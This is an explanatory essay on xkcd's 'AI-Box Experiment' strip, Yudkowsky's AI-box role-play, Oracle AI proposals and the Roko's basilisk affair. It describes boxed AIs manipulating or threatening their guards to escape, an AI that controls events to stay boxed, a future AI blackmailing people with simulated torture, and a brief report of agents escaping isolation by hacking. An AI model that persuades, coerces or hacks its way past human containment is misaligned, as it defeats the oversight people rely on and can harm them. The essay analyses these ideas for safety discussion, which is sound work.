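# xkcd 1450, "AI-Box Experiment", and the LessWrong reaction to it

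## What happens in the comic, and what is the AI-box experiment it parodies?

On 21 November 2014, the cartoonist Randall Munroe published *AI-Box Experiment*, strip 1450 of xkcd, his webcomic about science, mathematics and technology. In it, one character warns another that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) could talk its way out of any confinement. The other character opens the AI's box anyway, but the AI only wants to go back in.

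The strip takes its name from a role-playing game that Eliezer Yudkowsky invented in 2002. Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher, best known for arguing that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on the dangers of such an AI, and founded LessWrong, a forum about rational thinking whose members write a lot about AI.

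### The AI-box experiment

People repeatedly proposed to Yudkowsky that an AI be built on sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, and not be released until they were sure it was safe. On his web page about the AI-box experiment, he answers that "humans are not secure" and that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than a person, would make the programmers want to let it out. People usually replied that no words could do this, because a person can always keep saying no. Neither side had a transhuman AI to test this with, so Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself.

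In the AI-box experiment, two people talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. One plays a confined AI, and the other plays the Gatekeeper, who decides whether to let it out. If the Gatekeeper keeps the AI confined, the AI player pays a small sum ($10 in the first game and $20 in the second). The AI player wins only if the Gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. It does not count if the AI player tricks the Gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or gets the Gatekeeper to accept something a real AI could use to escape, such as the blueprint for a nanotechnology factory.

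The AI player may lie, threaten and manipulate, but only inside the fiction, and cannot offer the Gatekeeper real money or hire real thugs. The AI player also decides how any test inside the fiction turns out. If the Gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and both players then treat it as genuine, though the Gatekeeper need not care about it. The Gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may resist by any means, including dropping out of character or refusing without a reason. Yudkowsky wrote these rules down only after the second game. For the first two, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time, though he says he followed the later rules for the AI player in both.

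Neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky's reason is that people who read a transcript would say that particular argument would not have worked on them, and would still believe they were safe from all the others. He has refused to explain how he won, saying only that he used no special trick and "did it the hard way".

By his own account, Yudkowsky played five games and won three. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002. David McFadzean knew of that result and still could not imagine what even a transhuman AI might say to persuade him, but he let Yudkowsky out in July. People then began to offer stakes in the thousands of dollars, and Yudkowsky played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. The Gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote on LessWrong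 about trying not to care about the money going in, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive outside the game to win. That is one player's opinion, but it is consistent with Yudkowsky's results.

### What a few secret games can show

Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but one counterexample is enough to refute a person's claim that no words could ever make them open the box. A reader made this point in 2015 on explain xkcd's *AI-Box Experiment*, a page of the wiki where fans annotate every strip, noting that the sample is tiny but that Yudkowsky's opponents had said it could not happen at all. The next step in the argument is that if a person with a couple of hours sometimes gets out, a machine that argues far better and has more time should get out more often.

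Strictly, a Gatekeeper who loses refutes only that Gatekeeper. The next person to say "nobody could persuade me" can always answer that Russell and McFadzean were soft. But the losers had felt the same certainty, so the feeling is poor evidence of anything. Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, gives an unusually candid account of this. Datawitch at first thought the game a waste of two hours, since the rules allow a Gatekeeper to be as stubborn as they please, and after about four hours typed the words of release to another player, Ra. The post did not shake everybody. Two readers replied with offers to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could get the same result from them. Another, who had won as Gatekeeper, wondered whether people simply don't bother to report the games in which the AI stays in its box. If so, the published stories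 overstate how often AI players succeed. (One enthusiast who did keep count reported three wins and three losses as the AI by the end of 2013.)

Critics have also objected to the rules. In *About the AI-Box experiment*, posted on LessWrong, Timwi (2011) argued that they let the AI player win instantly, because a player who can produce a cure for cancer by announcing it can also announce a text that rewires the Gatekeeper's brain. Oscar_Cunningham replied that the AI player gets only what both players agree an AI could provide, and the Gatekeeper's position is that no such text exists. That seems right, and in any case the Gatekeeper still has to choose to open the box.

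Timwi's other complaint is harder to answer. A human playing the AI could threaten to have the Gatekeeper's real family killed, which a boxed AI could not do. JGWeissman pointed out that the rules forbid real-world threats, but Timwi answered that nobody outside the chat can know what was said in it. Datawitch's readers raised the same point thirteen years later. A Gatekeeper who reportedly released the AI may only have agreed to say so, perhaps in the hope that people would take the dangers of AI more seriously. Such a win would teach nothing about real boxes, because a real guard has no game to concede for the sake of a good cause. One reader suggested that, to protect the players' privacy, a trusted third party could read the log and report only whether an explanation like this is true.

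Even if the transcripts were published, the stakes in the game would still be lower than in reality. A Gatekeeper in the game knows that giving in costs a few dollars and hurts no one. A Gatekeeper may also give in just to end a miserable evening, whereas a real guard could get up and leave. When readers pointed out the low stakes, Datawitch replied that the AI player is at a disadvantage too, being only human and having only a few hours. Both points are fair, and nobody knows how they balance out, so the games can't tell us how likely a real boxed AI would be to talk its way out. But they do make it unwise to base a safety plan on the guards' confidence in themselves.

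### The comic, panel by panel

Two of Munroe's regular characters stand next to a laptop connected by a cable to a small box. Cueball is a plain stick figure, and Black Hat is a stick figure in a hat who makes trouble for his own amusement. Black Hat asks what is in the box, and Cueball tells him that it is the AI-box experiment. The second panel shows the box's label, which identifies the contents as a superintelligent AI and says "Do not open". Cueball explains that such an AI "can convince anyone of anything", so if it can talk to people, it can always convince them to let it out. Black Hat says, "Cool. Let's open it." He picks up the box, pulling the cable loose, then takes off the lid and shakes the AI out while Cueball shouts at him to wait.

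The AI, a small glowing star, hovers above the laptop and says in lower-case letters, "hey. i liked that box. put me back." Black Hat says no. The star flares until its light fills the panel. Cueball covers his face, and the AI demands in enormous capitals that they let it back into the box. Black Hat says, "Aaa! OK!!!" and holds the box open. The AI flies in with a "shoop". In the last panel, Black Hat and Cueball look silently at the closed box.

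In Yudkowsky's game, the AI player must overcome a Gatekeeper who intends to refuse. Black Hat has no such intention and lets the AI out before it has spoken. Yudkowsky deliberately excluded this case by giving the Gatekeeper sole power over the box, though he remarks that where security is lax, a real AI might instead win over "a night janitor with a cellphone". Black Hat is like that janitor, except that he needs no persuading. The comic is a rather good joke about boxing, because training guards to resist arguments doesn't help if someone with access to the box is curious enough to open it.

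Munroe also swaps what the two sides want. In the game, the AI player wants to get out and the human wants to keep it in, whereas Munroe's AI wants to go back in and has to overcome a human who refuses. It does so in one panel, so Cueball is half right about what the AI can do, but wrong that it wants to get out.

On the day the strip appeared, readers of explain xkcd disagreed about whether the AI *convinces* Black Hat. One argued that the blinding light is a threat, and that a threat is coercion, not persuasion. Another replied that Munroe could hardly write out a superintelligent argument, so the special effects stand in for one. The drawing fits the first reading better, since the AI offers no reason, Black Hat yelps, and nothing suggests that he has changed his mind. The distinction matters for Cueball's claim, which is about convincing people. It matters less for the AI-box experiment,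 where the AI player may make any threat inside the fiction and a Gatekeeper who gives in out of fear has still lost.

Like every xkcd strip, this one has title text, which appears when the reader hovers over the image. In it, Munroe says he is trying to create a superintelligence that will torture people forever if they never mocked "the Roko's Basilisk people". The next section explains this reference.

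Munroe has since returned to the AI box. Language Log's *Take A Hint* (2015) reproduces the title text of a strip published a year after 1450 and set in 2060. By then, the sociable AI that talks its way out of a box is becoming a relic, and its successors are too busy with their own simulations to notice that they are in boxes. In strip 2635, from June 2022, three AIs float above Cueball and another regular, Megan, and drone on about thought experiments. One wonders what would follow if the AI in the box told the human something. *Superintelligent AIs*, on explain xkcd, notes that none of the three is in a box itself. Munroe's caption adds that nobody should have been surprised, given that AI researchers built them.

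### An AI that likes its box

Annotators at explain xkcd suggest that the superintelligence wants to stay confined to protect everyone else. On this reading, it knows how dangerous it is and shuts itself away, as a "friendly" AI would, in Yudkowsky's sense of an AI whose goals are good for humanity. Another reading is that it cares about the box rather than people. One reader joked that the AI had seen so many cats on the internet that it now wanted only to sit in a box.

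As long as the lid stays on, a friendly AI and a box-loving AI behave alike. They part ways when somebody lifts it. A friendly AI has to consider what it does to Black Hat, while an AI that merely likes boxes has no reason to hold back. Munroe's AI complains that it liked the box and mentions nobody's safety, which suits the less comforting reading. (Another reader proposed that it wanted the cable, and through the laptop the rest of the world's computers. But the box is still unplugged in the last panel, and the AI raises no objection.)

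AI researchers had seriously considered an AI that wants to stay in its box before Munroe drew one. The annotators at explain xkcd link the strip to "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012), a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper discusses an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. One family of proposals in it, called motivational control, involves giving the AI goals that keep it inside instead of relying on barriers. As the annotators summarise the argument, building an AI that acts well in the world requires specifying exactly what acting well means, and people may not be able to do that for a long time. A goal such as "stay in the box and answer questions" might be much easier to specify, though still not easy. If so, people could have a safe AI to consult well before they knew how to build a safe AI that acts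 in the world.

LessWrong readers quickly saw that Munroe's AI shows how the goal of staying in a box could go wrong. In the thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one of them noted that an AI with this goal might still want to take over the universe, and Yudkowsky agreed. He wrote that an Oracle that will manipulate outside events so that it never has to leave its box is "not a very good Oracle design". Such an AI would have a reason to set up a second, unconfined AI outside to keep it in. A user called philh imagined a sequel in which the AI comes out an hour later for ten minutes and starts a chain of events that destroys all life on earth, so that no one can open the box again. TobyBartels thought the AI had already done this during its outing in the comic.

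The goal of staying in the box is dangerous because it concerns the future state of the world. Anyone who could open the box threatens that goal, so a capable AI with it has a motive to control people. A safer Oracle would answer questions and be indifferent to whether anyone opened the box. The promise of the Oracle proposal depends on whether that indifference is easier to specify than goodness.

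### Can an AI convince anyone of anything?

Cueball's claim was a guess in 2014, when no AI could sustain an argument, but researchers can now measure part of it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader without knowing which, and rated the position again. The AI models moved opinion about 13 points further than a neutral chat did, while elite competitive debaters, who had paid time to prepare and could earn cash bonuses, moved it 8.3 points further. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to a charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person over a neutral chat, and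 professional fundraisers raised them by under 7. The AI's advantage on opinions seems to come from the volume of information it provides, since an AI that had to write at human speed and length did no better than the debaters. In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on giving was no longer detectable. Current models also fall far short of Cueball's "anyone", since only 48% of the people who began by opposing a position supported it after talking to the AI. The participants were also paid volunteers with little to lose, and unlike a Gatekeeper they had not resolved in advance to refuse. Meanwhile, AI agents that their developers meant to isolate have escaped by hacking rather than persuasion, as Greenblatt (2026) describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’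 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of work by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

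## What is Roko's basilisk, and why was it a sore subject by November 2014?

Roko's basilisk, the subject of the comic's title text, is an argument that a LessWrong user called Roko posted on the forum on 23 July 2010. It holds that a future AI, even a benevolent one, might torture people who foresaw it and did too little to help create it. If so, just hearing the argument could put a person in danger. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject. The ban had made the argument famous by the time Munroe joked about it four years later.

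### The prisoner's dilemma and timeless decision theory

Roko's argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which two players each choose once, separately, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version on LessWrong's wiki, both get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays better ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing). Two players who reason this way end up with $1 each when they could have had $10 each.

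This looks even worse if you are playing against an exact copy of yourself. Both copies will make the same move, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Yet causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, recommends defecting, because under that theory only the effects of your choice count, and your choice doesn't cause your copy's.

Yudkowsky devised timeless decision theory (TDT) to handle such cases. It considers logical links between agents' decisions as well as causal ones, so an agent that follows it knows that by cooperating it also settles what its copy does. Two agents can cooperate if both follow TDT and each knows that the other does. In principle, the link needn't be perfect. With the wiki's payoffs, cooperating has a better average outcome if the other player's move is more than 62.5% likely to match yours.

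The link also doesn't require the players to meet, or even to live at the same time. Suppose Alice lives now and Bob is an AI that nobody has built yet. Alice has read Bob's source code and is certain that he will one day exist. The code makes Bob reward Alice if she has left him a large sum of money and punish her if she hasn't. Alice seems to have a reason to leave the money, though Bob has never contacted her. This is acausal blackmail, a supposed threat that works only because the victim predicts the blackmailer's behaviour.

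If Bob followed causal decision theory, Alice could ignore him. By the time he existed, she would already have left the money or not, and punishing her would use up resources without changing that. He would have no reason to punish her, and she could see this in his code. If Bob follows TDT, he can reason differently, because Alice predicts him by working through his code, so her prediction and his decision come from the same calculation. If he would decide not to punish her, she will have foreseen it and kept the money.

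But this link also gives Alice a defence. If she never pays blackmailers, and Bob can work that out, his threat gains him nothing and carrying it out is a waste again. Nobody has proved that following TDT means giving in to blackmail, and according to LessWrong's wiki, if it did, that would be a reason to look for a better theory. TDT was also unfinished. The article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a wiki mostly devoted to debunking pseudoscience, points out that Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on TDT leaves the formal statement of the theory for later.

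### From Bob to a benevolent AI

Roko put a benevolent AI in Bob's place. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning what humanity would want if it knew and understood more. About 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI could save many of them, so it would want to be built as soon as possible. Roko thought it might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or future) but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of the punishment would make people give more now. Roko admitted this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

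According to this argument, people who had never thought about existential risks would enjoy the good future the AI brought. People who had worked through the argument would be in the most danger, because they came closest to doing what Alice does with Bob's code. Many of them would be dead before the AI existed, but it could punish simulations of them. As RationalWiki notes, that threat can only influence someone who regards a simulated copy as themselves. Yudkowsky holds that view of personal identity, but many people don't.

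LessWrong readers had already encountered simulated torture in "The AI in a box boxes you", a story posted in February 2010 by Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote the paper on Oracle AI. In it, a boxed AI tells its guard, Dave, that unless he releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of him, each in exactly his situation. Every copy that also refuses will be tortured for a thousand subjective years. The AI then asks Dave how sure he is that he's outside the box. RationalWiki suggests that the basilisk may have begun as a tactic in somebody's AI-box game. That is a guess, but Munroe had good reason to mention the two ideas together.

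### What Roko wanted

In his post "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", Roko proposed a cheap way for donors to escape punishment. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen happens in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in at least one. Roko suggested buying a ticket and firmly committing to give any winnings to AI research, which he thought would satisfy the AI. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

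Roko offered his argument as a reason not to build an AI that follows CEV, but many retellings turn it into a demand that people fund AI research or face torture. Rob Bensinger explained this in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post from October 2015. Under Roko's post, a commenter named Gerard objected that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute before they brought in any donations. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that could not lead an AI to punish people who were trying to reduce existential risks.

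Bensinger attributes the mistake to a confusion about logic. A person who says that P implies Q may be arguing for Q, or may think Q is false or intolerable and be arguing against P, as Roko was. I think the misreading is easy to make because the post also discusses giving more money to avoid punishment, and the lottery trick is a way of paying the AI off. Roko objected to the blackmail but still took it seriously enough to look for a cheap way to comply.

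### The angry comment and the ban

Roko had mentioned in the post that one person at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was worried enough about this to have terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky quoted that remark and began his reply, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He told readers in capital letters not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to follow through. He wrote that the obvious policy was to accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He said he was banning the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences that motive.

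Yudkowsky's comment can easily be read as showing that he believed in the danger. He wrote that it takes a clever person to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". But the comment also makes sense as angry enforcement of a general rule against spreading ideas that might harm the people who hear them, even if they probably won't. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone foolish enough to imagine a blackmailer in detail knew enough to be at risk, and he wasn't sure he knew enough himself, but he still wanted people to be "EXTREMELY CONSERVATIVE" about such things. He later said he had been following a rule of this kind, an explanation the next section tests.

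The two readings overlap, since the rule only makes sense if some danger is possible, and in 2010 Yudkowsky clearly thought it was. But his comment does not endorse Roko's scenario, in which the benevolent AI does the torturing. Yudkowsky says the friendly AI's job is to cancel out the effects of blackmail so that no other superintelligence has a reason to try it. Few outsiders were likely to notice this difference in a comment with so much text in capitals.

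According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours. He left a notice in which he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would be enough to justify removing it even if everything in it were false, "which is hopefully the case". He also banned further discussion of the topic.

Roko deleted everything he had written on LessWrong and left. He came back briefly a few months later to say he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas", and he put the probability of harm at about 1 in 500. Another member tried to end the censorship by threatening to email right-wing bloggers each time Yudkowsky deleted a post. The emails would be meant to help get a harmful regulation passed, making a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. Consistent with his advice about blackmail, Yudkowsky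 did not give in.

### Where the word "basilisk" comes from

For some months people called Roko's text "the Forbidden Post". A user called cousin_it introduced the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. The basilisk of legend is a reptile that kills with a glance, but the modern sense of the word comes from "BLIT", a 1988 story by the British science fiction writer David Langford. A commenter had mentioned the story under Roko's post. In it, a terrorist named Robbo sprays walls with an image that kills anyone who sees it by crashing the mind, as bad data crashes a computer. He wears distorting goggles to protect himself, but later, in a police cell, his brain reconstructs the image from memory and he dies.

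Langford's image is an extreme case of an information hazard, meaning knowledge that can harm the people who have it or others. Real examples include the specifications of dangerous technologies. Roko's argument resembles the image only loosely, because the image kills anyone who looks at it, while the argument could lead to torture only for someone who modelled the AI closely enough to give it a motive. The argument could still frighten people who believed it, which is why RationalWiki compares it to a voodoo doll.

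### How the ban spread the story

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong about a horrible idea that the forum had to censor for its members' sanity. "Yes they really do believe that," wrote the editor, who had inferred it from Yudkowsky's comments. RationalWiki's coverage grew into a separate article, which was the main source on the affair for several years. When the comic led people to search for the basilisk, a reader in LessWrong's thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment* noted that RationalWiki's page was at the top of Google's results. Another reader thought Yudkowsky had no right to complain about that, because he had censored the discussion on LessWrong for years.

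The ban stopped LessWrong's members from correcting the story on their own forum. Moderators also deleted comments from old threads. RationalWiki says the deleted discussions were mostly full of counterarguments, which were the arguments most likely to calm frightened readers. Distressed LessWrong readers began writing to RationalWiki's editors for help. Although RationalWiki mocked LessWrong, its editors added a section to their article to reassure these readers, which LessWrong had refused to do. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, by the anthropologist Beth Singler, cites RationalWiki's copy of Roko's post because LessWrong had deleted the original.

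RationalWiki also helped spread the mistaken account of Roko's purpose. Its introduction presents the basilisk as a reason to support AI projects financially, although the same article later says that Roko wanted to change the AI's goal. Bensinger complains that RationalWiki said people used the basilisk as an argument to solicit donations but never named anyone who had done so. Other sites then repeated the claim. Business Insider told readers that the moral was to help the robots or be killed by them.

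The story was spreading before the national press covered it. On 15 June 2014, a user of the discussion site MetaFilter posted a summary, largely in RationalWiki's words, under the title *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). One reader replied that LessWrong's members were as rational "as Objectivists are objective or Scientologists are scientific". Another was astonished, having always thought LessWrong was a low-key forum about cognitive biases. A third objected to judging a community by its worst episode.

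A month later, on 17 July, the basilisk reached a much wider public through David Auerbach's article in the online magazine Slate, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach wrote that Yudkowsky censored the idea because he thought the idea itself was dangerous, which is a fair reading of the 2010 comment. He did not claim that Yudkowsky expected the AI to exist. But he also wrote that anyone committed to TDT makes the blackmail more likely by thinking about it, which assumes that a follower of TDT would give in. He said that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the premises, and repeated a friend's quip that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". As Bensinger points out, Auerbach never established how many members believed in the basilisk, if any.

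### What the title text means

Munroe's comic appeared four months after Slate's article. Its title text repeats Roko's threat but aims it at anyone who fails to join in the mockery. Both AIs punish people for failing to do something, and anyone who has read Roko's post or the title text can no longer claim not to know what that is.

The joke also contains a serious objection. If a future AI might punish people for failing to help it, another might punish them for failing to tell jokes, and nobody has much reason to fear one more than the other. A MetaFilter reader had made this point in June, imagining an AI that did not want to exist and punished the people who had helped create it. Philosophers make the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case hell is real. They reply that some other god might punish that belief. Roko accepted the comparison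 in 2020. explain xkcd's *1450* describes Munroe's AI as Roko's basilisk aimed at the opposite faction, with mutually assured destruction as the result. The two threats are not strictly incompatible, since a person could give away all their spare money and also make fun of the people who recommend doing so.

The annotators first suggest that "the Roko's Basilisk people" could mean those who take the threat seriously. They also suggest that Munroe thought some people really were trying to build such an AI, a misconception they trace to a wiki article that wrongly said Yudkowsky was asking for money to do it. The phrase might also cover Yudkowsky and his moderators, who had treated the idea as too dangerous to discuss. Each reading implies a recognisable group defined by the basilisk, yet Roko had argued against building the AI, and most of the LessWrong users who answered him had rejected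 his argument. Anyone who knew the story from RationalWiki or Slate would naturally take the phrase to mean LessWrong, where the ban was still in force.

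## What did Yudkowsky say on Reddit, and does his explanation hold up?

Yudkowsky wrote about the basilisk on Reddit both before and after Munroe's comic, and people often mix up the two replies. On 7 August 2014, three weeks after Slate's article, he explained at length in r/Futurology why he had deleted Roko's post and why he thought the basilisk didn't work. In November, he replied in an r/xkcd thread about the comic and devoted much of that reply to attacking RationalWiki.

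The confusion began early, when the comic sent newcomers to LessWrong and a reader in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* pointed them to both replies in a single sentence. Some accounts also date the long explanation to 2015, the year Bensinger quoted it in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. The correct date rules out the suspicion that Yudkowsky came up with his explanation to limit the damage from the comic, though he may still have been trying to limit the damage from Slate.

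Two of his remarks are hard to assign to either reply. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes him from Reddit, without giving a date, as putting a probability of "~0" on a friendly AI torturing people for not helping it exist. It also reports that he called removing Roko's post "a huge mistake". The first remark probably comes from November, because a LessWrong reader, TobyBartels, recalled having just seen it somewhere around the discussion of the comic.

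### Why he deleted Roko's post

In the August reply, Yudkowsky admits that he "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, called him an idiot and deleted the post. He says he was angry because he was shocked. Roko believed he had found an idea that would lead future AIs to torture anyone who had thought of it, and he promptly published it. Whether or not he was right, he was exposing his readers to something he believed was dangerous. Yudkowsky compares this to spraying the deadly image from Langford's "BLIT" on walls, and himself to the people who try to clean it off.

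Yudkowsky says he never believed Roko's version, in which an AI that follows CEV does the torturing. He dismissed that part so quickly that he forgot other people might not, and thought instead about the whole family of similar scenarios. He feared that some unknown variant would survive the obvious objections. He thought no variant could do anybody any good, so he saw no reason to keep the post up, however unlikely the danger was. He regrets leaving out lengthy disclaimers explaining that his anger did not mean he agreed.

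Much of this fits his 2010 comment, in which he warned about superintelligences in general and did not endorse Roko's version. He also replied in capitals and explained how the threat works, which is hard to reconcile with belief in a grave danger, because someone who thought a text could get its readers tortured would delete it quietly. A commenter under Bensinger's post blamed anger and haste, and hoped Yudkowsky would have acted differently if he had thought the risk was severe and not just "not-vanishingly-small".

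Yudkowsky's 2010 and 2014 accounts are less consistent about what was wrong with the post. In August 2014 he wrote that it never occurred to him "for a fraction of a second" that the post was correct, and that the danger lay in variants nobody had found. In 2010 he had treated Roko's own post as a possible motive for superintelligences to do evil, and had banned it partly to spare people nightmares. Readers in 2010 could not have gathered from this that the danger lay in improvements to the argument that did not yet exist. The passages that others have quoted from the August 2014 reply do not mention nightmares.

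Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of Yudkowsky and MIRI who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, advised newcomers to read all of Yudkowsky's comments about the basilisk in chronological order. Another LessWrong user complained that Yudkowsky's explanations had varied, because in some he seemed only to be protecting people whom the idea upset, while his 2010 comment showed that he thought some form of the blackmail might work. A third user, Jiro, said many people believed Yudkowsky had denied the basilisk altogether, when he had denied only the version that was causing trouble and still accepted the idea in principle.

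Jiro's description is accurate, and Yudkowsky says much the same in the August reply. What changed between 2010 and 2014 was mostly the emphasis, from the danger to the rule about handling dangers, and the later account makes him look calmer than he was. (One LessWrong user guessed at a motive he never mentioned, a fear that a few readers would give away everything they owned and make his institute look like a cult. There is no evidence for this, and another user answered that a hidden reason would be worse than the stated one.)

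The weakest part of his explanation is the claim that Roko's post had no possible benefit. Roko was arguing that CEV might be a dangerous goal to give an AI, which its designers would want to know. In the same passage as the "~0", Yudkowsky says that if he expected a design to torture people he "would just build a different AI instead", which is more or less what Roko recommended. This does not excuse publishing the post, since Roko could have raised the problem privately, but it does mean that the post was not a pure hazard.

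The explanation also accounts for the deletion much better than for the years-long ban on discussion that followed. As Bensinger points out, if Yudkowsky thought someone might repair the argument, he should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If he didn't think so, or stopped thinking so after some analysis, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to handle real hazards with care.

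### Why he thinks the basilisk fails

Yudkowsky's most obvious reason for dismissing the basilisk is that the punishment comes too late to gain the AI anything. Under causal decision theory, that reason is sufficient. But many theorists reject the conclusion that two rational players must always defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and Yudkowsky admits that most of their alternatives to causal decision theory, including his own timeless decision theory (TDT), also weaken this reason.

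He relies more on the argument that nobody knows enough to be blackmailed. A person would need the kind of knowledge that lets two followers of TDT cooperate, but about an AI that nobody has built, and he wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" has it. He had made this point on the economics blog Marginal Revolution on 20 July, in a comment that RationalWiki's editors preserve in a note. He compared the basilisk to the Necronomicon, the forbidden book in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and said a person would need fairly detailed knowledge of the monster Cthulhu before it started trying to eat their soul.

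He adds that the AI would do best if people feared torture but it never carried it out, since those who helped out of fear would already have given it what it wanted. Only someone who knew the AI extremely well could be sure that it wasn't bluffing, and Yudkowsky asks why anyone would go to such trouble to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threat. In the LessWrong thread, Vaniver raised the complication that a living blackmailer can make a show of ruthlessness, but an AI that doesn't exist yet can't, so people can only reason about it, well or badly. This hardly strengthens the case for the basilisk, since it leaves the frightened person with no evidence except their own reasoning.

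Yudkowsky said there were further obstacles but would not describe them, in case somebody found a way around the ones he had given. This is consistent with his rule about information hazards, but nobody can assess arguments he withholds. RationalWiki's editors complain that he did the same in an earlier Reddit thread, about two and a half years after Roko's post. They say he called his opponents' arguments flawed there without explaining why.

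An example with invented numbers shows how his three stated reasons fit together. Suppose the AI gains 10 from each person who gives in to the threat and loses 1 by punishing each person who refuses. If a share q of people give in, an AI that carries out its threat gains 10q and loses 1 − q per person threatened. It has a net gain when 10q is greater than 1 − q, which means q must be above 1/11, or about 9%. If 20% of people give in, the AI gains 1.2 per person. If 5% do, it loses 0.45, and if everyone refuses, it loses 1.

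If the AI is bluffing and 20% of people still give in, it gets 2 per person instead of 1.2. Carrying out the threat is better for the AI only if people can tell real threats from bluffs and more of them give in to real threats. With these numbers, the share would have to rise from 20% to over 27%. If people cannot tell the difference, as Yudkowsky argues, bluffing is better for the AI whenever anyone refuses.

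### Could the AI commit itself in advance?

In the LessWrong thread, a reader called Omid asked what would protect someone from the basilisk. TobyBartels recommended Alice's defence, a known policy of never giving in to blackmail. Jiro asked what would happen if the AI committed itself to punishing people who refused, even when it gained nothing from punishing them.

Such an AI would lose out wherever people refused, but so many others might submit, knowing it would follow through, that it came out ahead on average. Jiro compared it to a terrorist whose ideology drives him to pointless cruelty, which may sometimes hurt his cause but makes people who know about it more likely to do what he wants. The AI only has to commit itself before it learns what each person has decided.

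In the illustration, Jiro's AI acts on the assumption that q is above 1/11. If it is, the commitment benefits the AI overall, even though each punishment is a waste. The commitment would fail if everyone refused, but Jiro doubted that most humans could bind themselves to refuse. Jiro thought a person could escape either by committing to refuse before working out what the AI would do, or by reasoning too poorly to follow the argument to its end.

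The user bogus replied that committing first means little between agents who never meet, since each has whatever bargaining position it has. Bogus also wondered why a clever AI would threaten people when it could promise rewards, since people would prefer to deal with a generous AI. Jiro expected it to do both. Bogus added that nobody would build the AI if people refused, and Jiro answered that Roko's AI gets built anyway and makes its threat to be built sooner. Another user, wedrifid, objected that an AI cannot commit itself to anything before it exists, but warned that one person refusing is not enough, since others might give in and build it.

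Jiro's objection is effective against the argument that punishment comes too late, which TDT had already weakened, but much less so against the argument from ignorance. People living now make their choice before the AI exists, so its commitment can raise q only if they correctly foresee it, and that takes detailed knowledge that Yudkowsky says nobody has. Without that knowledge, an AI that binds itself would use resources to punish people whom its commitment never influenced. RationalWiki similarly argues that if the AI can't predict that you would refuse, its model of you is either too crude to bargain with or too unlike you for punishing it to count as punishing you.

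Yudkowsky has elsewhere described how he would treat an agent that commits itself first, though he was writing about such contests in general, not the basilisk. Suppose two players have $10 to share, and one vows to leave them both with nothing unless he gets $6. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player would average slightly less than the $5 Yudkowsky considers fair and gain nothing by committing first. With the numbers in the illustration, people could make the basilisk's threat worthless without refusing every time, as long as they gave in less than one time in eleven.

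None of this is a proof. In the undated Reddit passage, Yudkowsky asserts that under decision theories like his, rational agents should ignore blackmail threats, "and meta-blackmail threats and so on". In 2010 he had admitted that a formal proof would have to wait for a better version of TDT. In August 2014 he concluded more modestly that, as far as he knew, the basilisk did not work and had never harmed anyone in the way Roko described. The argument from ignorance supports that conclusion, at least for people who know as little about future AIs as everyone did then.

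### The quarrel with RationalWiki

This account of Yudkowsky's November reply relies on passages that people quoted or described elsewhere, mainly on LessWrong, and not on the r/xkcd thread itself. Yudkowsky singled out a sentence where RationalWiki's editors wrote that, under TDT, punishing a copy of you counts as punishing you. He called this a false statement that seemed "either malicious or willfully ignorant", because TDT takes no position on whether a copy of a person is that person.

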